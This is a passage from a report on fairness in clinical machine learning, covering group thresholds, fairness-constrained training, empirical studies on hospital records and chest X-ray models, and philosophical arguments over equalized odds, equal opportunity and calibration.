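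Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in this cost, because the lender loses money when its scores are poor for one group and so has a reason to improve them. The argument is weaker in medicine because much of the harm falls on patients. In the blood test example, the 150 additional missed cases harm people in group H, who cannot improve the test, while the company that sells it may lose no money.

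### How equal do the rates have to be?

Exact equality is not a realistic goal with a limited number of patients. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, adapted here to sick patients. If a sample contains two sick people from one group and three from another, sensitivity can be 0, 50 or 100 percent in the first group and 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent in the second, so the two are equal only if the classifier detects every sick person or none. Even in a large sample, thresholds that give equal rates will almost certainly give slightly unequal rates among future patients.

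Developers therefore often set a tolerance for the gap between groups. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing group thresholds that have a high probability of keeping the gap within a set limit in the whole population, not just in the sample. The method also caps the other error rate. A screening program could, for example, cap the overall false positive rate at 10 percent and the sensitivity gap at 3 percentage points, then maximize sensitivity within both limits.

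A tolerance can also make a lottery unnecessary. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing gaps of 5 percentage points was enough. For the blood test, the tolerance would have to be about 6.5 points if group L kept its cut-off of 1. The clinic could then use a cut-off of 1.31 in group H without a lottery, which gives a sensitivity of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. It would miss about 245 sick people in group H instead of 309.

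Roy and colleagues instead choose the group thresholds that give the smallest equalized odds difference while keeping overall accuracy at 96 percent or more of its original level. This accuracy requirement is a poor safeguard when a disease is rare, because flagging nobody satisfies equalized odds and is usually correct. In groups H and L, flagging nobody would raise the blood test's accuracy from 84 to 94 percent. Requiring a minimum sensitivity would be a better safeguard.

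### Does adjusting the thresholds give the best result?

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a risk score is close to the best possible estimate, adjusting it afterward gives a classifier close to the best one that satisfies the definition. The adjustment can fail badly if the program that produced the score discarded useful information.

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which adjusting a trained program's output cannot satisfy equalized odds and do better than chance. Suppose that 95 percent of people in one group are sick and 5 percent in another group of the same size. In both groups, a test is right for 90 percent of sick people and 90 percent of healthy people. A program trained only to make as few mistakes as possible will ignore the test and label everyone in the first group sick and everyone in the second healthy, because that is right 95 percent of the time. Its output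 then depends only on the group, so no adjustment can recover the test result. Using the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90 percent of the time. If the program had reported probabilities instead of yes or no, the test result would still have affected them and the adjustment would have worked. A hospital that plans to adjust a program should therefore ask for its scores as well as its yes-or-no outputs.

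Cruz and Hardt checked whether such failures are common in real data. They trained 11,000 models in 11 experiments, most of them using American census data on outcomes such as income and employment. Some were ordinary models, and others were trained with five fairness methods. In every experiment, the most accurate model with adjusted group thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of equalized odds violation.

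Earlier studies had often reported that more complicated methods did better. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which the more complicated methods started from better models or had to satisfy only a looser version of the definition. Fairness training can still be useful, since the most accurate model in three of their five main census tasks had been through it. They tested only tabular data, and a model's scores may be further from the best possible estimate of risk when it works with images.

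### Methods that change the training

The simplest changes to training give more weight to patients whom an earlier model got wrong or, in worst-group training, to whichever group currently has the largest average error. Neither method directly targets equal opportunity or equalized odds. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods reduce an average penalty on the model's probabilities, which can fall without closing the gap in error rates between groups at the threshold the clinic uses.

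Kurian and colleagues add a training penalty aimed at both error rates. In each small batch of training images, their program finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalizes the model if those sick patients score too low compared with healthy patients, or if those healthy patients score too high compared with sick ones. Together, the two parts of the penalty target equalized odds. Using only the part for sick patients would be closer to equal opportunity.

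Other methods let developers state the definition as a constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the developer limits how far each group's error rates may differ from the overall rates. The algorithm trains a classifier, checks the limits, gives more weight to the mistakes behind any violation, and trains again. For example, if sensitivity in group L is too low, it gives more weight to missing a sick person in that group. The method can target equalized odds, or equal opportunity if the developer drops the constraint on healthy people. It cannot target predictive parity or calibration. It produces a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each patient, so predictions still depend partly on chance.

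A further approach is to remove information about the group. In adversarial training, a second program called the adversary tries to guess each patient's group, and the classifier is penalized when the guesses are good. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, explain that the target depends on what the adversary sees:

- With only the classifier's output, the target is demographic parity.
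- With the output and the true outcome, it is equalized odds.
- With only sick patients in the adversary's training data, it is equal opportunity.

Whether the adversary receives the true outcome matters when prevalence differs between groups. A perfect classifier would flag 1,000 people in group H and 200 in group L. An adversary that received only the flags could predict group H for every flagged person and be right five times out of six, so training would push the classifier away from correct answers. If the adversary also received the true outcomes, the flags would not help it predict group any better. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that most fairness work on language software aims at equal opportunity, but the standard adversarial training method does not give the adversary the true outcome.

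The guarantees for this approach depend on a strong adversary. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that the success of the best possible adversary limits how large the equalized odds gap can be. A weak adversary may fail to predict the group even when the gap is large. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet the assumptions of their proofs.

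The table summarizes which definition each method can target.

| Method | Target | Must the clinic know a patient's group? |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold per group | Equal opportunity | Yes |
| Group thresholds with a lottery | Equalized odds | Yes |
| Constraints during training | Either | No |
| Penalty on both error rates | Equalized odds | No |
| Reweighting, worst-group training | Neither directly | No |
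| Adversary that sees the true outcome | Either | Not necessarily |

Not having to know the group is convenient, but it can make the task harder. If a program has only the blood test score, no single cut-off gives equal sensitivity, because sick people in group H have higher scores. The program could equalize sensitivity by flagging only people with scores between 0.5 and 3, which would find 77 percent of sick people in each group. But no doctor would accept this rule, because it leaves out everyone with a score above 3, and in group H about 159 of those 171 people are sick. An image or a full health record gives a program more information to use, partly because the program may be able to infer the group from it.

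### Better information for the group served worst

Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when it is no longer possible to get better data and measurements. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) cites a similar argument, that discrimination can arise because predictions are less accurate for some groups and that the remedy is to collect more data. Improving predictions for the group with the lower ROC curve makes both definitions easier to satisfy without harming the other group.

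The right kind of information depends on why the curve is low. If a network has seen too few images from a group, more training images may help. More training data would not help with the blood test, because the score itself separates sick and healthy people less well in group L, but a second measurement might. If the clinic tested everyone in group L twice and averaged the scores, and the errors in the two tests were independent, a cut-off of 0.75 would find 86 percent of sick people with a false positive rate of 14 percent, slightly better than the result in group H. In practice, whatever makes the test less sensitive in a patient may affect both measurements, so a different kind of test would probably add more.

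Noriega-Campero and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. Their program collects more information about people who are harder to classify and stops once the estimated risk is clearly high or low, much as a doctor orders further tests only when the diagnosis is uncertain. In tests on four datasets, including one on heart disease, it generally made fewer errors of both kinds than lotteries that used the same total amount of information. However, the researchers assumed that every piece of information costs the same, whereas a biopsy costs more than a blood pressure reading. In one dataset, on income, the groups were so different that the researchers found no way to satisfy equalized odds.

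### Practical objections to group thresholds

A clinic can use group thresholds only if it knows each patient's group. Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection, and their own method avoids it by using group membership only during training. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) partly addresses the problem for clinics that hold only records in which a patient's group may have been altered to protect privacy. The ordinary adjustment would not guarantee equal error rates between the true groups if it used these records, so the method corrects for the alterations. It still requires some information about each patient's group.

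The number of thresholds also grows quickly. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 32 combinations. Groups H and L together have 1,200 sick people, which would leave an average of about 38 per combination and a margin of error of about 13 points at a sensitivity of 80 percent. Under equalized odds, the lowest curve also sets the limit for everyone. Adding a group can lower that limit but never raise it, and with so few patients some curves will look low by chance. Kurian and colleagues reply by treating each sex, race and age band as a separate group, which would mean 10 groups instead of 32. But sensitivity can be equal between men and women, and between Black and white patients, and still be low for Black women.

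Racial categories are a further difficulty. With cut-offs of 1 in group H and 0.5 in group L, a patient with a score of 0.8 is flagged only if recorded as belonging to L. If the groups are races, it is unclear which cut-off applies to someone with one parent from each group, or to someone whose race different hospitals have recorded differently. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving people out, as Cruz and Hardt did by using only the four largest racial categories in the census data, but a hospital has to give every patient a result.

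Finally, group thresholds can treat two patients with the same score differently because they belong to different groups. This is uncontroversial for some characteristics, such as sex. Doctors already use a lower hemoglobin cut-off for anemia in women than in men. Race is more legally sensitive. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, which could make it hard to collect the information that the thresholds require. Neither law mentions diagnostic thresholds, so a hospital would need legal advice on how courts and regulators apply these laws. Training methods don't need a separate rule for each race, but a network that can infer race from an X-ray may still treat patients differently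 because of it, and this would be harder to detect.

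## What happened when researchers enforced the definitions on clinical models?

Researchers have tried many of these methods on hospital records, chest X-rays, eye scans and images of skin lesions. The methods can usually shrink the gap in error rates between groups of patients at the hospital that supplied the training data. Early studies found that this made the models less accurate for every group, while later studies often found that accuracy stayed about the same. Where researchers measured calibration, it usually got worse. Models with a small gap at one hospital did not reliably have a small gap at another.

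### Hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran an early large test on clinical data in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on three American databases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days |
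| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care, Boston) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care stay of more than 3 days, and of more than 7 days |

The researchers defined groups by age, by sex and, where the database recorded it, by race and ethnicity. This gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each one, they trained models with a penalty for differences in scores between groups. The equal opportunity penalty applied only to differences among patients who had the outcome, such as those who died. The equalized odds penalty also applied to differences among patients who did not have it. They tried each penalty at ten strengths, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest.

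Without a penalty, the networks were more accurate for some groups than for others. In the Stanford readmission model, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. The risk estimates were fairly well calibrated, and on average overestimated risk by less than 0.8 percentage points in every racial group. The overestimates were small partly because readmission is rare. Among Black patients, 5.8 percent returned within 30 days, and the overestimate was about an eighth of that rate.

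The penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds had much the same effect, even though equal opportunity is the weaker requirement. As either penalty got stronger, accuracy fell in every group, with few exceptions, and the risk estimates within groups generally became less well calibrated. The penalties sometimes also created new differences in calibration between groups, but the large differences affected only a few groups. A penalty for demographic parity had less predictable effects. At one strength, it raised the AUC for Black patients in the readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69.

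The equal opportunity penalty did not always work as intended. When Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah applied it by sex to the readmission model, the strongest penalty increased the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. When they applied it by age, it almost eliminated the differences between age groups in the scores of patients overall, but the AUC fell sharply in every age group. This suggests that the network had started to give nearly everyone the same risk, which satisfies both definitions but does not help identify the patients most likely to be readmitted.

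The study may overstate how much equalizing error rates would worsen a model's performance in a clinic. The researchers penalized differences in error rates at every threshold, whereas a clinic normally uses only one. They also kept the network settings that had worked best without a penalty, and they acknowledge that constraints might have produced milder trade-offs than penalties did. None of the outcomes is a diagnosis, and readmission and length of stay depend on hospitals' decisions as well as on how ill a patient is.

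### Equal groups or a better result for the worst group?

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues looked for the same drawbacks in chest X-ray classifiers in 2022. They compared methods designed for equalized odds with methods designed for "minimax fairness", which measures a classifier by its performance in the group it serves worst. The two aims can conflict. If a new classifier raises sensitivity from 70 to 75 percent in one group and from 80 to 90 percent in another, it is better under minimax fairness, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 10 to 15 points.

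The team trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for the labels "no finding", fracture and pneumothorax (air around the lung). They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex, or age. They describe their results for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR as representative, and these were discouraging for both kinds of method.

The three methods that added an equalized odds penalty equalized sensitivity and false positive rates only when the penalty was strong. At that strength, AUC was considerably lower and calibration was much worse. No group benefited at any strength, since every gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. None of the methods for helping the worst-performing group did significantly better than simple balancing, which trains the network on equal numbers of images from each group. Two of these methods seemed to produce less accurate and less well-calibrated classifiers.

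The labels limit what these results can show. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that software had labeled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1 percent of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

Later studies confirmed that equalizing error rates tends to harm calibration, but they found that the loss of accuracy is often avoidable.

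### 3,456 models trained on one hospital's X-rays

In the largest of the later experiments, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, twelve settings per method and three random starting points. The labels were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Patients were grouped by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. Besides ordinary training, the methods included two that change how much weight each group gets and two adversarial ones that remove information about the group.

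For each grouping, the team compared the rates of missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80, so their main results concern equal opportunity. With ordinary training, the age gap reached 30 percentage points. For cardiomegaly it was 20 points, and both worst-group training and an adversarial method could close that gap with a similar AUC. The pattern held when the researchers measured the AUC of the worst group instead of all patients, and when they repeated the experiment on skin and eye images.

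This is a better result than Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had obtained. One likely reason is that equalizing one error rate is easier than equalizing two. Another is that AUC doesn't always show when a model has become worse. In the blood test example, a model could close the gap in sensitivity by overstating the risks in group L, giving someone with a score of 1 an estimate of 10 percent instead of the correct 2 percent. Each group's AUC would stay the same, because the model would still rank the patients within each group in the same order, but group L would have many more false alarms.

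Yang and colleagues found signs of this trade-off. For "no finding", models with a smaller gap between groups in missed disease tended to have a larger calibration gap, which is the difference between groups in how far the estimated probabilities are from the actual rates.

| Groups defined by | Correlation between the two gaps |
|---|---|
| Age | −0.85 |
| Sex | −0.73 |
| Race | −0.64 |
| Sex and race | −0.45 |

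A correlation of −0.85 means that the trade-off was very consistent across models, but it does not measure how much calibration a hospital would lose by closing the gap. The fairer models for "no finding" also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a summary of PPV across thresholds. A developer who reported only the AUC and the gap in missed disease would overlook the worse calibration, F1 scores and average precision.

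### Does a small gap at one hospital carry over to another?

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on images from five other datasets, collected in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but the fairer models in Boston were not generally fairer on the other datasets.

In five of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere were negatively correlated, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair on the other images. The correlation was positive but weak (below 0.5) in another three combinations and stronger in the remaining eight. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race to 0.98 for pleural effusion by age. Only one of the outside datasets, CheXpert, records race, so the findings on race depend on a single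 outside hospital.

One model, trained on CheXpert to recognize "no finding", missed disease in men and women at practically the same rate at Stanford. On the Boston images, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was no gap there to correct.

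These results do not contradict the proof by Asiaee and Aryan that equalized odds still holds when prevalence changes, because the proof assumes that the disease looks the same as before and that the thresholds do not change. Hospitals use different X-ray machines and treat different patients, so the disease may look different, and Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset. Some of the failures may therefore come from the thresholds rather than the models, and a hospital could correct those by adjusting its thresholds.

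A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. The team compared eight ways of choosing one using only the Boston data, and tested them on 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and grouping. Picking the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' groups led, on average, to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversarial one gave the smallest gaps on outside data.

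The published P values make the evidence for this advice look stronger than it is. One is about 10⁻⁹³, far smaller than a rank test on 42 pairs of results can produce. The researchers probably ran the tests on 1,000 resampled versions of those results, as Yang, Liu and colleagues seem to have done in their study of CheXzero. The 42 combinations also share many patients, so their results are not independent. Choosing a model with little demographic information is a reasonable starting point, but a hospital would still have to measure the gaps among its own patients. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data.

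### Do newer methods avoid the earlier costs?

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 reduce gaps with little or no loss of AUC. There is much less evidence that they also preserve calibration, and some of the improvements depend on very few patients.

Kurian and colleagues tested their penalty on both error rates in two datasets, one of 3,300 eye scans, about half from patients with glaucoma, and one of 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Their measure of unfairness is zero when groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. If two groups had the same sensitivity but false positive rates of 10 and 20 percent, the classifier would score 0.25. The table gives the average over groupings by age, race and sex.

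| Dataset | Unfairness, ordinary training | Unfairness, new penalty | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans | 0.354 | 0.226 | −0.006 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.254 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The penalty halved the violation of equalized odds on the X-rays with almost no loss of AUC. Five older methods had reduced the violation to between 0.154 and 0.195, with AUC losses of 0.008 to 0.022, so the improvement over them was fairly modest. On the eye scans, the team also tried each half of the penalty alone. The half aimed at missed disease, which is closer to equal opportunity, reduced unfairness to 0.255, and the half aimed at false alarms reduced it to 0.248.

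The study does not report equal opportunity separately. Its second measure, "Equality of Opportunity across Multiple Subclasses", averages sensitivity and specificity, so it also reflects false alarms. Both measures are ratios between the worst and best groups, which can improve either because the worst group gains or because the best group loses. The researchers did not measure calibration, and they tested each classifier only on images from the same dataset as its training images. All the X-rays came from patients with at least one of the three conditions under study, so the false positive rates may not apply to screening healthy people.

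Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, tried to equalize a model's confidence in its diagnoses across groups. Their training penalty measures how much higher the model scores the correct diagnosis than the alternative, and grows when this margin differs between groups. The clinic does not need to know a patient's group to use the model. The team tested the method on 10,015 images of skin lesions, with six groups defined by age and sex, and on 10,000 eye images for glaucoma, with eight groups defined by age, sex and race.

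| | Skin cancer, ordinary | Skin cancer, new method | Glaucoma, ordinary | Glaucoma, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in sensitivity | 50 points | 26 points | 41 points | 31 points |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The method narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), a news item about the study's publication in a journal that August, presented the results as proof that AI can close the gap without losing accuracy, though it also reported that gaps remained. The improvement in the AUC for glaucoma was not statistically significant. The published counts of missed skin cancers also show that the figures for some groups are based on few patients.

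| Group | Cancers in the test set | Missed, ordinary training | Missed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41 to 60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41 to 60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |
| All | 379 | 64 | 46 |

The new method missed fewer cancers in every group, so it did not narrow the gap by lowering any group's sensitivity. But a single patient changes the sensitivity for the youngest men by 12.5 points. The gap calculated from the counts is also smaller than the headline figures. It falls from about 28 points (between women aged 41 to 60 and women up to 40) to about 20 points (between women aged 41 to 60 and men up to 40). Differences between the three training runs might explain part of the discrepancy, since the average of three gaps can be larger than the gap between three-run averages.

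Simple reweighting, which gives more weight to underrepresented patients, did nearly as well on skin cancer, with a gap of 28 points and the same AUC of 0.97. This fits the earlier finding that complicated methods did not beat balancing the data. The new method did better on a measure that combines both error rates. Its average deviation from the overall rates was 0.058, compared with 0.081 for reweighting and 0.146 for ordinary training. For glaucoma, the largest gap in false positive rates fell only slightly, from 22 to 19 points. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues did not set out to measure calibration.

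Their study also suggests that some of the gaps come from further training. When they trained eight general-purpose and medical models on the skin images in the ordinary way, all eight became more accurate, but the sensitivity gap widened in seven. In a similar experiment on glaucoma, sensitivity among white women under 60 fell from 80 to 17 percent. The trained model classified nearly all of them as healthy, with high confidence.

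The opioid-treatment study by Wang and colleagues gives separate results for the two error rates. Its models predict early dropout rather than a diagnosis, and it covers 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment. The most accurate of the four models tested used boosted decision trees and had an AUC of 0.69. The table shows its ratios between Black and white patients, where 1 means equal rates.

| Method | Equal opportunity ratio | Predictive equality ratio |
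|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Reweighting before training | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Constraints during training | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Group thresholds | 0.99 | 0.96 |

All three methods came close to equal opportunity but somewhat less close to equal false positive rates. Part of that difference comes from comparing rates as ratios, which make the same absolute gap look larger when the rates are lower.

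The gaps closed mostly because the groups' error rates moved toward each other. The published gaps and ratios imply that the unadjusted model wrongly predicted dropout for about 57 percent of Black patients and 30 percent of white patients who did not drop out. With group thresholds, the rate fell for Black patients and rose for white patients, to just under 40 percent for both. In other cases, error rates became worse in both groups. Group thresholds also worked poorly for a neural network, whose false positive gap by race fell only from 28 to 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues think this is because most of the network's estimates were close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold had little effect.

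Another way to avoid leveling down is to stop aiming for equal error rates across groups. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. Their training method is designed to reduce the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping overall accuracy high.

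With groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together, the average false negative rate across groups fell from 14.2 to 12.5 percent at one hospital and from 10.8 to 10.2 percent at a children's hospital. When the method treated race and gender separately, the rate at the first hospital fell only to 13.2 percent. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both hospitals, but the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, dropped from 0.67 to 0.64 at the children's hospital.

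Lett and colleagues also reduced the average calibration error across groups, from 0.083 to 0.065 and from 0.111 to 0.080. But they used a different method on separate models, so the experiment does not show that one model can have both benefits. The study also does not test equal opportunity, because an average false negative rate does not measure how much the rate differs between groups.

Admission is also a problematic outcome to predict because it is a doctor's decision, not a disease. At the first hospital, 39 percent of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14 percent of Black patients'. Differences in age and illness may account for much of this gap. But if doctors sent home some Black patients who needed admission, a model that copied those decisions would look accurate, as would a model that copied faulty X-ray labels.

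## Are unequal error rates unfair to patients?

Closing a gap in error rates can make a model less accurate or less well calibrated, so it matters whether the gap was unfair. Philosophers disagree about this, mostly in papers about courts and loans, partly because they disagree about what entitles a patient to be flagged. If having the disease does, sick patients in every group should have the same chance of being flagged. If the risk that a clinic can estimate from the evidence does, patients with the same estimated risk should get the same decision, even if error rates then differ between groups.

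### Equal claims among the sick

The argument for equal opportunity has three premises:

1. A sick person has a claim to be found, because treatment depends on it.
2. The strength of that claim depends on the disease and on what treatment can achieve, not on the person's group.
3. People with equally strong claims should have the same chance of detection.

It follows that sensitivity should be the same in every group.

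*Fair equality of chances*, presented at an AI ethics conference, states the third premise in general terms. People who are equal in whatever justifies a claim to a benefit should have the same expectation of it, regardless of their group. This principle leads to equalized odds if the true diagnosis justifies the claim and the flag is the benefit, and to equal predictive values if those roles are reversed. Believing in equal chances therefore does not settle which definition is right.

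The second premise can fail. If a cancer grows faster in one group, a missed case does more harm there, and sick people in that group arguably have a stronger claim to detection. Equal sensitivity would then detect too few of their cancers. The third premise is more controversial, because a clinic does not know who is sick when it decides whom to flag.

### Equal claims among the healthy

Supporters of equalized odds also argue that healthy people should not face a higher risk of a false alarm because of the group they belong to. A false alarm can lead to a biopsy, weeks of worry or unnecessary treatment, and a healthy person gains nothing from it.

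Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, express both claims in one formula. They assume that a missed case harms a patient by one fixed amount and a false alarm by another. A sick patient's expected harm is then the harm of a missed case times the false negative rate, and a healthy patient's is the harm of a false alarm times the false positive rate. If expected harm should be the same in every group, for sick patients and for healthy ones, both error rates must be equal across groups, which is equalized odds.

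Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9. The earlier classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent in both groups misses 10 percent of sick people, so every sick person has an expected loss of 0.9. But healthy people have an expected loss of 0.1 in group H, where the false positive rate is 10 percent, and 0.2 in group L, where it is 20 percent.

This conclusion depends on comparing the two groups separately among the sick and among the healthy. Suppose the false positive rate were 10 percent in both groups, so that the classifier satisfied equalized odds. The average loss over everyone would still be 0.18 in group H and about 0.12 in group L, because more people in group H are sick. The conclusion also assumes that each mistake does the same harm in both groups. If people in one group live far from a hospital, a false alarm is a greater burden on them. Pfohl,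 Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out limited capacity, differences in how well treatment works and biased records.

Another reply is that the testing that produces false alarms also protects the people who receive them, because nobody in group L knows beforehand who is healthy. A person in that group might reasonably accept a false positive rate of 20 percent if finding 90 percent of cases required it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the person is to be sick and how much each kind of mistake would hurt them, not on the false positive rate in group H.

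### Borderline cases

Both arguments compare group averages, which depend on who is in the group. In the earlier smoking example, a program that flags all heavy smokers finds 91 percent of lung cancers in one group and 53 percent in the other. But in both groups it finds every cancer among heavy smokers and none among other people, so group membership doesn't affect a person's chance of detection once smoking is taken into account.

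Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to all definitions of fairness based on error rates. In their view, a fair decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, meaning the same risk threshold. Whether the standard is the same depends on how people at the threshold are treated. Error rates also count people far above or below it, so they vary with each group's mix of clear and borderline cases. Economists call this problem "infra-marginality".

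In a 2023 rewrite of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the objection to diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affected 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans. If a clinic offers a blood test to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5 percent, the false positive rate is 79 percent among Asian Americans and 67 percent among white Americans.

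If the threshold correctly balances the downsides of the blood test against the benefit of early treatment, people above it are better off with the test and people below it are better off without it. Moving each group's threshold to equalize error rates would therefore harm people in both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated that testing 75 percent of each group would require thresholds of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. Equalizing false positive rates would require much the same change, since about nine in ten people in each group do not have diabetes.

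False positive rates can also change even when nobody's treatment changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example about arrests for minor crimes, which has a medical equivalent. Suppose a clinic extends screening in group H to another 9,000 healthy people at very low risk and flags none of them. The number of false alarms stays at 900, but the false positive rate falls from 10 to 5 percent.

These examples show that error rates can differ even when a clinic applies the same standard to everyone, but the gap may still harm patients. In the smoking example, the program misses almost half the cancers in the second group. A developer who noticed this could look for other predictors of cancer in people who do not smoke heavily.

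The objection also assumes that the risk estimates are correct. If the diabetes model leaves out race, it underestimates risk for Asian Americans and overestimates it for white Americans. A 1.5 percent threshold then works like a 3 percent threshold for Asian Americans and a 1 percent threshold for white Americans. In this case, applying the same standard to everyone requires information about race.

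### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses an imaginary case to argue that error rates can differ without unfairness. Each person receives a coin marked with its chance of landing heads and is sent at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for every coin with a marked chance above 50 percent. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks imply.

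| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 with 75 percent, 8 with 12.5 percent | 10 with 60 percent, 10 with 40 percent |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12, of whom 9 get heads | 10, of whom 6 get heads |
| Sensitivity | 90 percent | 60 percent |
| False positive rate | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| PPV | 75 percent | 60 percent |

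If heads stands for having a disease, the program violates equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Hedden argues that it is still perfectly fair, because it uses only the relevant information, ignores which room a person is in, and predicts as well as anything could. He concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness, since a fair program cannot violate a necessary condition of fairness. The gaps arise because room A has clearer cases. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, because the base rates are equal, with half the people in each room getting heads.

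Hedden examined eleven criteria and rejected all but calibration within groups. He gives a separate argument for keeping it, that without calibration the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. He does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and a medical version of an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel shows why it isn't. A clinic could give all 10,000 people in group L a risk estimate of 2 percent, the group's prevalence. The estimates would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 10 percent the clinic would flag nobody and miss all 200 sick people.

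*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarizes a reply Hertweck co-wrote, argues that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints". One important difference between coins and patients is where the probabilities come from. The number on a coin describes that coin, whereas a patient's risk, as Paulus and Kent point out, is an estimate based on other people whom a model treats as similar. Another model may give the same patient a very different figure.

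This matters because the estimates can be less informative for one group. Suppose six of the ten coins in room B marked 60 percent always land heads and four never do. The marks are calibrated, but the program could have predicted every coin correctly with a closer inspection. If somebody inspected the coins in room A more carefully, people in room B would have good reason to complain. Patients would have a similar complaint about a classifier trained on too few images from their group.

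Diagnosis usually resembles this second version of the example. A tumor is either present or absent when the scanner takes the image, so the uncertainty comes from limited evidence. A defender of equalized odds can therefore accept Hedden's conclusion about the original coins and still apply the definition to diagnosis. Predicting whether someone will have a heart attack in the next ten years is more like the original coin example, because the outcome may not yet be determined.

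Hedden anticipates part of this reply. He says the argument also works for behavior that does not depend on chance, provided people are assigned to the rooms at random. But a gap between randomly filled rooms is due to luck and would even out over many repeated allocations, whereas a gap between men and women that recurs across sets of patients is not luck in that sense. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike his rooms, affect people's lives and their data. He also accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, though he denies that it is unfair in itself.

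### Would a patient be better off in another group?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues specifically against equal false positive rates, using the example of a teacher who grades papers in two class sections. A grade of B counts as the positive result, so an A paper that gets a B is a false positive.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
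| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that get a B | 10, of which 2 deserve an A | 20, of which 4 deserve an A |
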